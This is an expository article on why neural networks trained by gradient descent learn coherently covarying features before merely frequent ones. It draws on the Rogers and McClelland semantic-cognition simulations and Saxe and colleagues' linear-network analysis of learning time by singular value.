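# How Frequency and Coherence of Features Shape Learning Speed and Representation in Gradient-Trained Networks

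## Features, items and gradient training

A neural network consists of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes those strengths in small steps until the network produces the right output for each example in its training data. A network that has to report many facts about many things learns some of them long before others. The order depends heavily on how often a fact occurs in the data and how consistently it occurs together with other facts.

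What a network learns first can have little effect on how it organises the rest. Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, trained a small network to report the properties of plants and animals. The properties it learned fastest were those shared by every plant and animal in the data, such as being able to grow, and these contributed almost nothing to the internal patterns that distinguish one item from another. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found a related early phase in linear networks and in convolutional networks, which process images. In this phase, the networks' responses matched the average of the correct answers, whatever the input. Human volunteers trained over three days showed signs of the same phase.

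These are small networks on small tasks, but large language models also learn different things at different times. They train by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through more than a hundred training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The average error falls smoothly, but the error on a single token in its context mostly drops within one short stretch of training, which comes early for some tokens and late for others. These measurements don't explain why a given token is learned early. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers part of an explanation. It finds that models learn broad categories, such as verb against non-verb, sooner than fine ones, such as differences of tense.

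### Four items, seven features

A very small dataset is enough to show the problem. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with five properties. The table below adds two more properties, "grow" and "roots".

| Item | grow | move | roots | fly | swim | bark | petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
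| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of items | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Each row is an item, one thing the network trains on. Each column is a feature, a property that an item has or lacks. Knowing that an item can grow still leaves four candidates, while knowing that it can move leaves two and knowing that it can fly leaves one, so the most common feature in the table is the least useful for telling the items apart.

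### How the network learns the table

Take a network that receives an item and has to output its features. It has four input units, one per item, and seven output units, one per feature. Presenting the canary means setting the canary unit to 1 and the other three to 0. Between input and output lies a hidden layer, whose units belong to neither. Every input unit connects to every hidden unit and every hidden unit to every output unit. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. In the linear network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, a unit simply adds up what arrives:

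$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{W}^1\mathbf{x}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}^2\mathbf{h}$$

Here **x** is the input, **h** is the activity of the hidden layer, **ŷ** is the list of seven predictions, and **W**¹ and **W**² are the two sets of weights. The network represents each item as a pattern **h**. Because only one input unit is on at a time, the canary's representation is the list of weights leading out of the canary unit. Because each item has its own unit, the input doesn't show that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak. If the canary and the salmon end up with similar representations, it is because the network was trained on their features.

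The error for an item is the sum of the squared differences between its true features **y** and the predictions. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error and how steeply, and then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers it. A constant λ, the learning rate, scales the size of the step. For the linear network this gives two rules:

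$$\Delta\mathbf{W}^2 = \lambda(\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}})\mathbf{h}^T, \qquad \Delta\mathbf{W}^1 = \lambda\,\mathbf{W}^{2T}(\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}})\mathbf{x}^T$$

The first rule changes the weight from a hidden unit to an output unit by the learning rate times the output unit's error times the hidden unit's activity. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the hidden unit's activity is 0.2, and the network outputs 0.1 for "fly" on the canary, where the right answer is 1. The error is 0.9, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. That change alone raises the output from 0.1 to 0.1036. Training repeats such steps, and one pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

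The second rule passes the same errors back through **W**² to the weights that set the representations. Backpropagation is the general method for doing this across several layers. While **W**² is still small, little of the error gets through, so the representations change slowly.

The two sets of weights also differ in whom they serve. The weights leading out of the canary unit change only on canary examples, since that unit is off the rest of the time. Every item uses **W**². When a training step on item *i* corrects its prediction of feature *m* by changing **W**², the prediction of *m* for any other item *j* shifts too, by

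$$\lambda\,(y_m^i-\hat{y}_m^i)\,(\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_j)$$

The last factor measures the overlap of the two representations as the sum of their unit-by-unit products. When two items' representations overlap strongly, a correction for one is also applied to the other, whether or not it reduces the other's error.

Training starts from small random weights. If the weights were all exactly zero, **h** and **W**² would both be zero and neither rule would ever change anything. Because the weights are small, the linear network's representations of the four items all begin close to zero and therefore close to one another. Differentiation is the growth of the distances between them during training.

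### The Rumelhart network

Much of the early evidence comes from a somewhat larger network that David Rumelhart introduced in 1990 and Rogers and McClelland adapted. Its item layer has one unit for each of eight plants and animals (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon), and its relation layer has one for each of four contexts ("is a", "is", "can" and "has"). When "canary" and "can" are on, the network should turn on only grow, move, fly and sing among its 36 attribute units. Activity passes from the item layer to a representation layer of eight units, then to a hidden layer, which also receives the relation, and from there to the attributes. Because the relation never reaches the representation layer, an item produces the same pattern there in every context, as Rogers and McClelland point out in *Semantics Without Categorization*. Each unit beyond the two input layers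 adds up its inputs and passes the total through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−total), which keeps its activity between 0 and 1. Early in training, the representation units all stay near 0.5 for every item, so the eight patterns overlap almost completely and what the network learns about one item carries over to the other seven. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight change after every example, the network needed about 3,500 epochs to bring every attribute within 0.1 of its target.

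### Frequency, coherence and complexity

Frequency here always means the share of training examples in which something occurs. In the table, it is 100 per cent for "grow" and 25 per cent for "fly". Research on gradient descent also uses the word for the frequency of waves, which can mislead anyone searching the literature. In that sense, a function that goes up and down many times over an interval has a high frequency. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026) derives conditions under which gradient descent fits one such frequency before another. This kind of frequency describes the shape of the function to be learned, and has more to do with complexity than with how common anything is.

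Coherent covariation is the tendency of some sets of features to be present together and absent together across items. For a single pair, the covariance is the share of items that have both features minus the product of their separate frequencies. "Move" and "roots" never occur together, so their covariance is 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, as far from zero as two yes-or-no features can get. The link is as strong as it would be with a positive sign, since an item with roots does not move. The covariance of "grow" and "move" is 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0, because every item grows, and a feature that never varies cannot covary with anything, however frequent it is.

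If we add a feature "red" to the table and give it to the salmon and the rose, it is as frequent as "move". Its covariance with "move" is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, and its covariance with "roots" is also zero. Both "red" and "move" covary weakly (0.125 in size) with the four features that each belong to a single item. Only "move" also covaries strongly with another feature, so the two features differ in coherence even though they are equally frequent.

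The Rumelhart network's training data also contains a frequent feature that is less coherent than a rarer one. Three items are yellow, the daisy, the canary and the sunfish, but they share little else that sets them apart from the other items. Only two items have wings, the robin and the canary, but wings come with feathers, flight and the name "bird". Rogers and McClelland found that the network learned about the canary's wings sooner than about its colour, which an account based on frequency alone cannot explain. They also warn against reading too much into single pairs, because two features that covary only with each other have little influence on the representations. The influence comes from the whole set of covarying features, and Saxe and colleagues quantified the strength of that set with the singular value.

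Complexity is how hard a feature is to compute from the input. All features in the four-item table are equally complex, because each item has its own input unit and every feature is computed directly by adding up weights. Networks of this kind are therefore good for isolating frequency and coherence, but they leave out complexity, which matters a great deal when the input is an image or a sentence.

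Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, isolated complexity instead. They gave networks 32 binary inputs and trained them to output two features at once. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which any three of those inputs predict no better than chance. The two features occurred equally often and were statistically independent, so neither frequency nor covariation could explain a difference between them. In a further experiment, the researchers also varied frequency, with one easy and one hard feature present in half of the examples and another of each kind in a tenth.

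A feature's complexity can be measured in more than one way. Lampinen and colleagues call their hard feature harder because, among other things, it takes a larger network to compute, more data to learn in a way that generalises, and more weight updates. The number of weight updates can't explain learning order, because if "complex" means "slow to learn", complex features come late by definition. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a measure that does not depend on training time. They add the length of a function's description to the length of the data's description given that function. A complex feature takes longer to describe, so it is worth using only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the added length. Because a larger dataset leaves more room for such savings, they predict that networks move from simple features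 to complex ones as the amount of training data grows, and networks in their partly synthetic benchmark did so.

### Predicting a feature and representing it

Researchers usually say a network has "learned" a feature when it predicts that feature correctly. Rogers and McClelland required outputs within 0.1 of their targets. Lampinen and colleagues generally required more than 95 per cent accuracy on examples outside the training set. How much the feature shifts the network's representations must be measured separately.

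A hidden layer of two units could represent the canary as (3, 1), the salmon as (3, −1), the oak as (−3, 1) and the rose as (−3, −1). The canary is then 2 units away from the salmon and 6 from the oak. Whether an item can move determines the first number and is unrelated to the second, so "move" accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in these patterns (3² out of 3² + 1²). "Grow" accounts for none of it. A layer of logistic output units, with a suitable constant added to each unit's input, could still compute all seven features in the table correctly from these patterns, so a network can be perfectly accurate even when its hidden layer represents the features very unequally.

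The 90 per cent is the share of the variation in internal activity that a linear regression can predict from a feature's value alone, which Lampinen and colleagues call the representation variance explained by that feature. In their experiment, the network ended with perfect test accuracy on both the easy and the hard feature, but the easy one explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The network also learned the easy feature first, but this head start accounts for only part of the gap. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

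## Why features that vary together are learned before features that are merely common

The Rumelhart network learned that the canary has wings before it learned that the canary is yellow, although more of the training items are yellow than have wings. This happened because of how the weight changes for different items combine. The effect is visible in the representation layer, where all items have nearly the same pattern when training begins.

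In Simulation 3.1 of *A PDP Theory of Semantic Cognition*, a draft of their 2004 book, Rogers and McClelland paused the network's training at several points and recorded the pattern that each of the eight items produced. In each epoch, the network processed every item with every relation once, in random order. Rogers and McClelland then clustered the patterns by similarity, joining the two closest, then the next closest, and so on until all were in one tree.

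| Epoch | State of the network |
|---|---|
| 50 | All eight patterns look alike, with activities near 0.5. Any grouping is weak and random. |
| 100 | Plants and animals have separated. Within each group there is no reliable order yet: the oak is closer to the rose than to the pine. |
| 150 | Trees, flowers, birds and fish form four pairs, and each item has its own pattern. |
| 1,500 | Every correct output is above 0.6. |
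| 3,500 | Every output is within 0.1 of its target. |

The eight patterns first separated into two groups, one of plants and one of animals, which later split into smaller groups and finally into single items. Rogers and McClelland call this progressive differentiation. The correct grouping was in place after 150 epochs, about 4 per cent of the training, but the distances between the patterns kept growing well after that.

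### Shared features add up, distinguishing features cancel

Features that vary together are learned first partly because items that share them produce similar errors. Early in training, the oak, the pine, the daisy and the salmon all produce much the same activity throughout the network. The oak and the pine have many features in common, so the same output is wrong in much the same way for both, and the weights leading out of their two input units move in similar directions. The salmon has different features and therefore different errors, so its weights move in a different direction. The daisy has more in common with the trees than with the salmon, so its weights move in a direction closer to theirs.

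This explains why the plants drift away from the animals. But birds and fish also have different features, and it's not obvious why they don't drift apart at the same time.

Suppose that the four animals (robin, canary, salmon and sunfish) still have one and the same representation **h**, and hold it fixed for a moment. In a linear network, a correction for one animal then changes the prediction for all four by the same amount. If we sum the corrections over a group of *n* items before applying them, the prediction of feature *m* changes in each epoch by

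$$\Delta\hat{y}_m = \lambda\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h})\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_m^i-\hat{y}_m) = \lambda\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,n\,(\bar{y}_m-\hat{y}_m)$$

where ȳ is the share of the group that has the feature. The prediction stops changing when it reaches that share.

Let the learning rate be 0.1 and the overlap **h**·**h** be 1. All four animals can move, so in the first epoch each adds 0.1 and the prediction of "move" rises from 0 to 0.4. It reaches 0.64 in the second epoch and 0.99 by the tenth. Only the robin and the canary can fly. In the first epoch the two birds add 0.2 to the prediction of "fly", and the fish add nothing because a prediction of 0 is correct for them. In the second epoch the birds raise the prediction by 0.16 and the fish lower it by 0.04. By the tenth it is 0.50, and the birds' two upward corrections of 0.05 cancel the fish's two downward corrections of 0.05. The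 network now predicts "move" almost perfectly, but its prediction of "fly" is off by 0.5 for every animal. More training of the same weights won't reduce that error. The network can predict "fly" correctly only if it represents the birds and the fish differently.

### Error travels back through weights that already work

On each canary example in a linear network, the rule for the weights into the hidden layer moves the canary's representation by

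$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_{\text{canary}} = \lambda\sum_m (y_m-\hat{y}_m)\,\mathbf{w}_m$$

where **w** with the subscript *m* stands for the weights from the hidden units to the output for feature *m*. Each feature pulls on the representation in proportion to two things, how wrong its prediction is and how large its outgoing weights already are.

Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 0.5 to "move" and 0.02 to "fly", and the errors on these features are 0.4 and 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, "move" changes the unit's activity for the canary by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, and "fly" changes it by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001. Although the error on "fly" is larger, "move" has twenty times as much influence on how the network represents the canary.

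This is why the network's representations of the birds and the fish stay similar at first. Their errors on "fly" have opposite signs and should push the representations apart, but the errors pass back through weights that training has not yet organised, so very little of the error signal reaches the representations.

Rogers and McClelland measured the effect in Simulation 3.1. They presented the canary and recorded the average error that reached the representation layer from three sets of outputs: those that separate plants from animals, such as "move" and "roots"; birds from fish, such as "fly" and "gills"; and the canary from the robin, such as "sing" and "red". When plants and animals were beginning to separate and the output for "move" was beginning to rise, the plant–animal features produced a much stronger error signal than the other two sets. That signal later faded because a feature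 that the network already predicts correctly produces no error.

Rogers and McClelland's companion article, *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, describes the process as a feedback loop. Several features belong to all the plants and none of the animals, or the other way round. Their weak errors accumulate until the two groups have slightly different representations. The forward weights can then use that difference to predict "move" and "roots", and they grow. Larger forward weights pass back larger errors, which push the groups further apart, and the larger difference makes the forward weights grow further. Growth is slow while both the difference and the weights are small, and fast once both are sizeable, which is why each split looks sudden. Saxe and colleagues later derived the timing of such stages for linear networks.

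The loop starts late for the birds and the fish. While the animals share a representation, the corrections for "fly" and "swim" mostly cancel in the forward weights, so these weights stay small and pass back little error. A small remainder still builds up. After plants and animals split, it becomes large enough to start a second round, which separates the birds from the fish, and eventually a third, which separates the robin from the canary.

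### Three yellow items and two with wings

While all eight items have nearly the same representation, the prediction of "yellow" moves towards 3/8 and that of "wings" towards 2/8, by the arithmetic above, so the network at first predicts the more common feature more strongly. Once the network separates the birds from the fish, its prediction of "wings" can rise towards 1 for both birds, since both have wings. This separation does not help it learn "yellow", which is true of the canary but not the robin, the sunfish but not the salmon, and the daisy but not the rose. Within each of these pairs, the corrections for "yellow" keep cancelling until the network represents the two items differently.

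*A PDP Theory of Semantic Cognition* reports a simulation in which the learning curve for "yellow" tracked that of "sing", a feature that only the canary has. "Yellow" is three times as frequent as "sing", but the network mastered the two at about the same time because both depend on telling the canary from the robin. Within a given stage of differentiation, frequency slightly changed how strongly the network activated a feature, but it did not change when the network mastered it. This is expected if predictions settle at the feature's average within each group of similar items.

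This evidence is only suggestive. The training set is tiny, and the frequencies differ only slightly, at three items against two. The features also belong to different relations ("is yellow", "has wings", "can sing"), each with its own list of competing attributes, so they differ in more than frequency and coherence. Later simulations with names, described below, control frequency much better.

### Why pairs of features are not enough

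The world contains too many correlated pairs of features, most of them useless, for pairwise correlation alone to explain what the network learns first. The psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues illustrated this problem with the colour white. Nearly all washing machines and polar bears are white, but whiteness seems to matter to what a polar bear is and not to what a washing machine is. Many psychologists concluded that children must start life with some guide to which correlations deserve attention. Rogers and McClelland argue that this guide can come from the data, because the network responds to whole sets of features that vary together.

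The equation for the canary's representation is a sum over all features, so if ten features separate the same two groups of items, their errors push the representations in the same direction and the pushes add up. Two features that vary together perfectly but are unrelated to any others add two small pushes in a direction to which no other feature contributes.

The feature "wings" varies together with a large set of other features. Across the eight items, its covariance with each of "feathers", "fly" and the name "bird" is 2/8 − 2/8 × 2/8 = 0.19. Its covariance with "move" is 2/8 − 2/8 × 4/8 = 0.125. Only animals have wings, so even a feature found only in birds helps to separate the animals from the plants. The covariance of "yellow" with "move" is 2/8 − 3/8 × 4/8 = 0.06, and with "wings" it is 0.03.

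Rogers and McClelland computed the eigenvectors of the table of these covariances to see each set of features as a whole. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each feature. They describe the first as the list for which the product of any two numbers comes as close as possible to the covariance of the two features. "Move" gets a large positive number and "roots" a large negative one, because their covariance is strongly negative. Each later eigenvector does the same for whatever the earlier ones leave unexplained.

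The first eigenvector in Simulation 3.1 separates plants from animals, the second birds from fish, the third trees from flowers, and the fourth red items from yellow ones. The next three distinguish individual items within the pairs, and no systematic variation remains after the seventh. Wings therefore have a large weight in the second eigenvector, while yellow, though more frequent, does not have one until the fourth. Features such as "grow", which every item has, have almost no weight in any eigenvector. The order of the eigenvectors closely matches the order in which the network's representations split.

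This doesn't require a preference for broad categories. Toys and tools are both broad categories, but neither has many features that all its members share and the other lacks, so a network would be unlikely to separate them early. Sharing many features also doesn't guarantee that two items end up close together. Rogers and McClelland point out that the network will not represent a group of items as similar if the features they share don't vary with many others.

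### "Animal", "bird" and "canary"

Infants distinguish animals from furniture before they distinguish dogs from fish, which fits a network that splits broad groups first. But children learn to say "bird" before "animal" or "robin", which seems to contradict this pattern. Psychologists call "bird" a basic-level name, meaning one at the intermediate level that people normally use for an object.

Rogers and McClelland explain the difference by what the network has learned before naming begins. A network might already separate the birds from the fish but still represent the two birds as very similar, and likewise the two fish. If it is then trained on "animal", "bird" and "canary" four times each per epoch, the names are equally frequent, so any difference in how fast it learns them must come from its representations.

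"Animal" occurs once with each of the four animals. Learning it for the canary also helps the robin a lot, but the salmon and the sunfish only a little. "Bird" occurs twice with the canary and twice with the robin, and every occurrence helps both. "Canary" occurs only with the canary, but because the robin has nearly the same representation, the network also becomes more likely to label the robin "canary". The next time the robin appears, training reverses most of that change.

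As an illustration, let a correction count as 1 for the item that receives it, 0.9 for the item most like it and 0.2 for the other two animals. In the first epoch, before the errors have shrunk, the canary's output for "animal" receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.3. Its output for "bird" receives 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, while each fish's output for "bird" receives an unwanted 0.8, which leaves a gap of 3.0 between birds and fish. The canary's output for "canary" receives 4, but the robin's output for the same name receives 3.6. That leaves a gap of only 0.4 between the two birds, which the network must tell apart to use the name correctly. So the network learns "bird" first, "animal" second and "canary" last.

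If we run the same calculation at an earlier stage, when all four animals have identical representations, "animal" receives 4 for every item and the network cannot use "bird" to distinguish the birds from the fish. It would therefore learn "animal" first. The basic-level advantage depends on the network having already separated the intermediate groups, and Rogers and McClelland argue that children have done this by the time they begin to name things.

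#### Testing the explanation with names

The researchers also trained a larger network on 21 items: thirteen animals and eight plants. In one simulation, basic-level names occurred three times as often as other names, roughly matching the researchers' word counts from recordings of mothers speaking to young children. The network learned the basic names first and activated them most strongly throughout training. In a second simulation, every name occurred equally often, and the basic names had only a slight lead, which became negligible after about 2,000 epochs. Frequency therefore matters more for names than the comparison of "yellow" with "wings" suggests, at least when one name is three times as common as another.

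However, the slight lead of basic names over specific ones is more impressive than it looks. "Bird" applies to four items and "robin" to one, so the two names appear equally often overall only if the robin is shown with "robin" about four times as often as with "bird". Specific names still did not overtake basic ones on average.

Specific names did overtake basic names for unusual items. The penguin cannot fly, can swim and is big, and the network learned to call it "penguin" before it learned to call it "bird". For the sparrow, a typical bird, the order was reversed. Across the sixteen items with specific names, the correlation between how typical an item was and how far its specific name led its basic name was −0.82, averaged over ten runs. For several hundred epochs the network called every bird except the penguin a "bird", much as children sometimes refuse to call a football a ball.

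A third simulation is the book's best test of coherence. Names again occurred equally often, but Rogers and McClelland changed which other properties the items shared.

| Properties given to the items | Names learned fastest |
|---|---|
| The original properties | Basic ("bird"), by a small margin |
| Only properties that separate plants from animals | General ("animal") |
| Only properties that separate trees, flowers, birds, fish and mammals | Basic ("bird") |
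| A random fifth of all properties for each item | Specific ("robin") |

The names and their frequencies were the same in all four conditions. Only the pattern of the other properties differed, and this pattern determined which level of name the network learned fastest. Name frequency alone therefore cannot explain the four different results.

### Objections to the model

One reason to doubt these results is that each item has its own input unit. Real objects share visible similarities, and a network that receives these as input might learn features in a different order.

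Rogers and McClelland tested this with a version of the 21-item network that had no item units and instead received each item as a pattern of visible properties, such as colour, size, wings and petals. They chose the properties so that birds resembled birds and trees resembled trees, but no visible property belonged to all the animals or to all the plants. The distinction between plants and animals was present only in the outputs that the network had to learn, such as "move" and "roots". The network still separated plants from animals first and the narrower groups later, in results averaged over five runs from different starting weights. Its representations mainly followed the visible resemblances only at the very beginning of training.

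In the same network, one coherent feature came to outweigh several incoherent ones. The researchers tested the network on new items without changing its weights. Four were ordinary birds. A fifth bird had wings but otherwise shared very little with the four, while a fish shared five of its six visible properties with at least half of them. Early in training, the network represented the fish as more similar to the four birds than the fifth bird was. Later in training, it represented the fifth bird as more similar. Wings vary together with many other properties in the training data and the fish's shared properties do not, so the network had learned to give wings more influence, even though nobody had marked them as important.

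The choice of features is harder to defend. Rogers and McClelland decided by hand that the network would learn about skin, roots and movement, so a critic can say that they built in the categories it later discovered. They reply that if every label were replaced with an arbitrary code, so that "skin" became A1 and "roots" became A2, the network would learn exactly as before, because learning depends only on which features occur together. If "has skin" seems an odd thing for a child to notice, "has eyes" could replace it without changing the result.

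This reply shows that the labels don't matter, but the choice of features may still matter. If the researchers had listed twenty properties that go with being yellow and only one that goes with being a bird, the network would probably have separated items by colour first. They accept a version of this point themselves. By using a single unit for "move", the modeller makes a flounder's swimming and a gazelle's running the same thing. They add that the model initially treats this unit like any other. A flying red robin shares "move" with a walking white goat and "red" with a red rose. Movement becomes the better basis for grouping because it varies together with more of the other features.

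The objection matters more if the model is meant to explain how children learn. That explanation requires assuming that the distinctions infants make first are those with the strongest covariation in their experience, and Rogers and McClelland openly say they presuppose this. The model can explain gradient descent without that assumption because, whatever features the training data contain, corrections for features that similar items share will add up and the rest will tend to cancel.

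This account may not carry over to data that nobody has sorted into features. In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, Jain, Lake and Gureckis call the hand-coded features a well-known limitation and set out to make the model work with raw pixels. A network given pixels must first work out whether the picture contains wings, so complexity can also affect the order of learning.

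## How the strength of a pattern sets its learning time in linear networks

The simulations with the Rumelhart network show the order in which a network learns sets of features, but they don't provide a formula for when it learns each set. Saxe and colleagues found a formula by leaving out the logistic function, which makes the network linear. If a linear network starts from small weights, the time it takes to learn a pattern depends mainly on one number, the pattern's strength in the training data. A pattern twice as strong takes about half as long to learn.

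A linear network with two layers of weights can't compute anything that one layer couldn't, because multiplying **W**² by **W**¹ gives another weight matrix. But it trains differently, because gradient descent changes the two matrices separately and the size of each affects how fast the other changes.

### Weight changes over a whole epoch

If the learning rate λ is small, the weights barely change within an epoch, so we can add up the changes for all items as if the weights stood still. Write the four-item table as a matrix **O**, with one row per feature and one column per item. Because the canary turns on only its own input unit, the product **W**²**W**¹ has the same layout, and its entry for "fly" and the canary is the network's current prediction of whether the canary can fly. The errors for all items and features are therefore **O** − **W**²**W**¹, and the two learning rules become

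$$\tau\frac{d\mathbf{W}^1}{dt} = \mathbf{W}^{2T}(\mathbf{O}-\mathbf{W}^2\mathbf{W}^1), \qquad \tau\frac{d\mathbf{W}^2}{dt} = (\mathbf{O}-\mathbf{W}^2\mathbf{W}^1)\mathbf{W}^{1T}$$

Here *t* counts epochs and τ = 1/λ, so a learning rate of 0.01 makes τ equal to 100 epochs. Saxe and colleagues average over the *P* items instead of summing, which only moves a factor of *P* into τ.

Both equations contain the same error, multiplied by the other layer's weights. This is the feedback loop from the simulations in algebraic form. The equations are hard to solve directly because the change in each weight depends on products of many others, but they become easy once we split the table into patterns that do not affect one another.

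### Splitting the table into modes

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of such patterns, called modes:

$$\mathbf{O} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,\mathbf{u}^\alpha\mathbf{v}^{\alpha T}$$

Each mode α consists of a list **v** with one number per item, a list **u** with one number per feature, and a singular value *s* that gives the mode's strength. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1. The **v** lists of different modes are at right angles to each other, as are the **u** lists. The four-item table has four modes.

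| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | *s*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Animal–plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Canary–salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak–rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

A mode's *s*² is a sum of squares, one for each feature. The number squared is the total of the mode's numbers for the items that have that feature. In the animal–plant mode, this total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for "move", −1 for "roots", and 0.5 or −0.5 for each of the four features that only one item has. It is 0 for "grow", whose four numbers cancel, so *s*² is 1 + 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 3. In the uniform mode, *s*² is 7, and "grow" contributes 4 of that. The strongest pattern in the table therefore consists largely of the one feature that every item has, and it shifts all four representations by the same amount.

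Both frequency and coherence contribute to the singular value. Suppose *K* features belong to the same *n* items and to no others, and these items have no other features. This block forms a mode of its own with *s* = √(*nK*). One feature shared by four items therefore has the same strength, 2, as two features shared by two items or four features of a single item.

### The S-shaped growth of a mode

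Now suppose that each mode has its own separate path through the hidden layer. Let *w*₁ be the strength with which the first layer carries the mode to the hidden layer and *w*₂ the strength with which the second layer carries it to the output. The network then reproduces the mode with strength *a* = *w*₁*w*₂, and the matrix equations reduce to

$$\tau\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s-w_1w_2), \qquad \tau\frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s-w_1w_2)$$

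If *w*₁ and *w*₂ start out equal, they stay equal, and we can follow their product alone:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

The growth rate is the product of what the network already has, *a*, and what it still lacks, *s* − *a*. While *a* is tiny, the mode grows exponentially at the rate 2*s*/τ. The animal–plant mode doubles every 0.20τ and the canary–salmon mode every 0.35τ. As *a* approaches *s*, the remaining error shrinks and growth stops. Starting from a small strength ε, the full curve is

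$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/\varepsilon}$$

This is an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. It never quite reaches *s*, so Saxe and colleagues count a mode as learned when it comes within ε of *s*. Solving for the time gives

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{(s-\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon^2} \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

The formula for learning time divides by the pattern's strength, but the starting value ε appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.000001 roughly doubles every learning time and doesn't change the order in which the patterns are learned. It also makes the transitions look more sudden, because the flat part of the curve gets longer while the steep part that follows stays the same length.

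### Two layers of weights against one

A network with a single layer of weights follows a simpler equation. The strength *b* of a mode changes by τ d*b*/d*t* = *s* − *b*, so if it starts near zero,

$$b(t) = s\,(1-e^{-t/\tau})$$

Every mode reaches 63 per cent of its final strength *s* after a time τ, whatever the value of *s*. It comes within ε of *s* after a time τ ln(*s*/ε), without the division by *s*. The table compares the two networks for ε = 0.001.

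| Mode | *s* | Two layers: halfway | Two layers: learned | One layer: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.65 | 1.49τ | 2.98τ | 7.88τ |
| Animal–plant | 1.73 | 2.15τ | 4.31τ | 7.46τ |
| Canary–salmon, oak–rose | 1 | 3.45τ | 6.91τ | 6.91τ |

With a learning rate of 0.01, the two-layer network learns the modes after about 298, 431 and 691 epochs. The one-layer network learns all of them at about the same time, though the strongest mode takes slightly longer because it starts further from its target. Both networks can represent the table perfectly and train on the same data, so the order of learning comes from the second layer of weights.

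The same calculation explains progressive differentiation. Up to a rotation, which does not affect distances, the representation of item *i* has one coordinate per mode, equal to √*a* times the item's number in that mode. Animals and plants move apart as the animal–plant mode grows, and the canary separates from the salmon only when the next mode grows. Saxe and colleagues also applied their formula to items at the ends of a branching tree, like species in a family tree. If every branch splits into the same number of branches, the learning time grows exponentially with depth in the tree.

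### Equal frequency, different learning times

The four-item table allows a cleaner comparison than that of "yellow" with "wings" in the Rumelhart network. If we give a new feature, "yellow", to the canary and the rose, it is exactly as frequent as "move". The modes become:

| Mode | *s*² | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| All items, the yellow ones somewhat more strongly | 8.16 | 2.79τ |
| Animal–plant | 3 | 4.31τ |
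| Yellow items against the other two | 1.84 | 5.32τ |
| Canary and oak against salmon and rose | 1 | 6.91τ |

The first mode alone brings the prediction of "yellow" to 0.66 for the canary and the rose and to 0.47 for the salmon and the oak, so the network hardly distinguishes the yellow items from the other two. The animal–plant mode changes none of these values, because one yellow item is an animal and the other is a plant. Only the third mode brings the predictions to their targets of 1 and 0. The first two modes bring "move" within 0.1 of its target for every item. The network therefore learns "move" about one τ before "yellow", although the two are equally frequent.

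The network learns "move" earlier because "roots" divides the items in the same way. If we also give the salmon and the oak a feature that the yellow items lack, such as "dull", the animal–plant and yellow–dull modes both have *s*² = 3, and the network learns them at the same time.

Saxe and colleagues made the same addition, with "brightly coloured" in place of "yellow", to show that the modes depend on the whole dataset. The salmon's own features do not change. But in the original table the salmon is not part of the mode that separates the oak from the rose, while in the new table it is part of all four modes, including one that puts it on the same side as the rose. How quickly a network learns a feature therefore depends on more than the items that have it.

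### Why the network predicts for a while that salmon can fly

Between stages, a two-layer network makes errors that nothing in its training data supports. To predict whether an item has a feature, the network adds the contributions of all modes, each equal to *a* times the feature's number times the item's number. For "fly" and the salmon, the fully learned uniform mode contributes 0.25, the average over all items. The animal–plant mode adds another 0.25 because half of the animals fly and no plants do. The canary–salmon mode contributes −0.5, which brings the total to the correct value of 0. The network learns this mode last, so its prediction that the salmon flies can reach about 0.5 before falling to 0.

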